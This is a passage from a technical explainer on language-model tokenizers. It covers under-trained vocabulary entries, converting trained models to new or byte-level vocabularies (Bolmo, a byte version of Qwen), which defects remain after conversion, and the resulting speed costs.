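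They estimate that if 10% of the vocabulary is useless, those entries account for 2.6% of the parameters of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 0.5% at 32 billion. Their method does not change non-Latin entries, which have the same problem. For example, Qwen's vocabulary has the Chinese idiom "莫名其妙" ("baffling") as entry 115135 and the meaningless fragment "莫名其" as entry 115134.

Resetting an unused row of the embedding table, for example to the table's average, does not teach the model anything about the token. It makes sense only if the model is then trained on text containing the token, as when a developer assigns a new meaning to a spare entry.

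Exempting rows from weight decay when their tokens do not occur could help preserve what the model has learned about rare tokens. Land and Bartolo think this probably makes under-training less severe, but they know of no systematic comparison in recent models. A developer who uses this setting should scan the output rows instead of relying on row length.

### Changing the tokenizer of a trained model

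A company may want to give a model a better tokenizer without paying to retrain it. The main difficulty is finding embeddings for the new vocabulary entries, according to *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Some methods estimate each new embedding from the old ones. Others train a copy of the model with the new tokenizer to match the original's behaviour.

Minixhofer and colleagues moved OLMo 2 1B to vocabularies of 200,000 and 400,000 entries, which included multi-word tokens. The larger tokens made the model faster with little loss of quality, but only up to a vocabulary size between those two. Beyond that size, scoring every entry took too much computation.

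Replacing a tokenizer removes the old under-trained entries but can create new ones. The training that follows is usually short, so the model sees few examples of a rare new entry. An entry that occurs 1,000 times per trillion tokens appears only 40 times in 40 billion. A replacement vocabulary should therefore contain fewer rare entries than the vocabulary of a model trained from scratch.

### Models that read bytes

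A byte-level model needs only 256 ordinary vocabulary entries, plus control tokens. An English token averages about four bytes, so a simple byte-level model processes about four times as many positions for the same text.

In *Byte Language Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained byte and subword models from scratch. Byte models predicted text better at the same number of parameters, but subword models did better for the same amount of training computation. For a given compute budget, the best byte models were smaller than the best subword models and trained on about 3.2 times as much text per parameter. Byte models were much better at manipulating letters. On a spelling test at 3 billion parameters, they scored 99.9% and subword models scored 80.8%.

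Converting an existing model is cheaper. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a university notice about a study published in *Nature* in October, puts the cost at less than 1% of the usual training. The same nine researchers had described the method in the *Bolmo* preprint. Their converted model works as follows:

1. Each byte gets an embedding. The model adds the row of the longest old subword entry that ends at that byte.
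2. A small network processes the bytes, and another component groups them into patches of about the size of a token. It looks one byte ahead to decide where a patch should end.
3. The original model's layers process one vector per patch, much as they used to process one per token.
4. A second small network writes the output byte by byte.

In the first stage of training, the original layers stay fixed while the new parts learn to imitate the old tokenizer and embeddings on 9.8 billion tokens of text. In the second stage, the whole model trains on another 39.3 billion tokens.

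The resulting model, Bolmo 7B, scored 75.1% on character tasks, against 56.0% for the original Olmo 3 7B, partly because its training included spelling exercises. It scored slightly higher on code (40.7% against 39.5%) but lower on mathematics (48.9% against 55.3%). Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the continued training itself.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, used a simpler conversion without patches. They cut Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 by keeping the 256 byte entries, 35 control tokens and 93 spare places, then retrained the model for about 1,430 GPU-hours. Its scores on several mathematics, programming and general knowledge tests changed little, but its score on a Chinese exam fell by about 4.5 percentage points.

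### Which defects disappear, and which remain

A pure byte vocabulary has no usernames, spam phrases or word fragments. The 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8 text still have untrained embeddings, as do any spare entries, but a developer can list these in advance and block them.

The byte entries can be under-trained after a conversion. In the original Qwen model, 99.4% of Chinese characters never passed through the single-byte entries, so those entries had learned little about Chinese. Zhang and colleagues retrained the model on Chinese and English only, then tested it in 22 languages. It copied a sentence perfectly in all 22, but without a reasoning step it translated and answered questions properly in only 11. In Hindi, it gave the capital of India as "Hindi". A repetition test, the usual way to find glitch tokens, would have missed these failures.

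Deleting the old rows can also remove knowledge. On a test of which of four Chinese characters sounds the same as a given one, the original model scored 96.5% and the byte version 57.5%.

Bolmo keeps the old subword table as an additional input, so old defects could survive there. Rows for fragments should improve in the second stage of training. When the model reads " include", for example, the longest old entry ending at the "d" is " includ", so that row is updated every time the word appears. But a username that never occurs in the new training text still has an untrained row, which the model would add to the username's last byte. Minixhofer and colleagues say they could generally get the same quality without the old table by using a larger first network, though less efficiently.

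The byte models that Wang and colleagues trained use another extra table, with rows for short byte sequences. The rows for rare sequences could be under-trained too. Neither study tested its models for glitch tokens.

Byte models have their own failures. Random sampling can combine bytes into an invalid or wrong character, and a filter can block only the invalid ones. In Zhang and colleagues' model, 46% of answers contained a repeated sequence of eight units. The usual penalty for repeating a token did not help, because every common byte appears within a few steps and the penalty lowers all their scores together.

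### The cost in speed

| | Bolmo 7B | Original Olmo 3 7B | Byte version of Qwen3.8-27B | Original Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | about 125 bytes per second | about 150 | 24 English characters per second | 115 |
| Reading a long prompt | about 1 second for 72,000 bytes | about 0.8 seconds | 29.6 seconds for 65,536 bytes | 4.5 seconds |

The two pairs ran on different hardware, so speeds are comparable only within each pair. The byte model writes about 17% more slowly than the original when it uses patches, and at about a fifth of the original speed when it doesn't. Bolmo can become faster than the original at about 6.6 bytes per patch or more, but quality gradually falls as the patches get larger. The Bolmo figures are for one request at a time, and Minixhofer and colleagues had not yet optimised the model for serving many users at once.

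A model without patches can recover some speed by guessing several bytes ahead and checking the guesses together. This works well because the later bytes of a word or character are often easy to predict. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the byte model accepted 3.4 times as many guessed tokens as the subword model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that guessing ahead would bring their model to 70–80% of the original's speed for a single user, but only about 40% with 16 requests at once.
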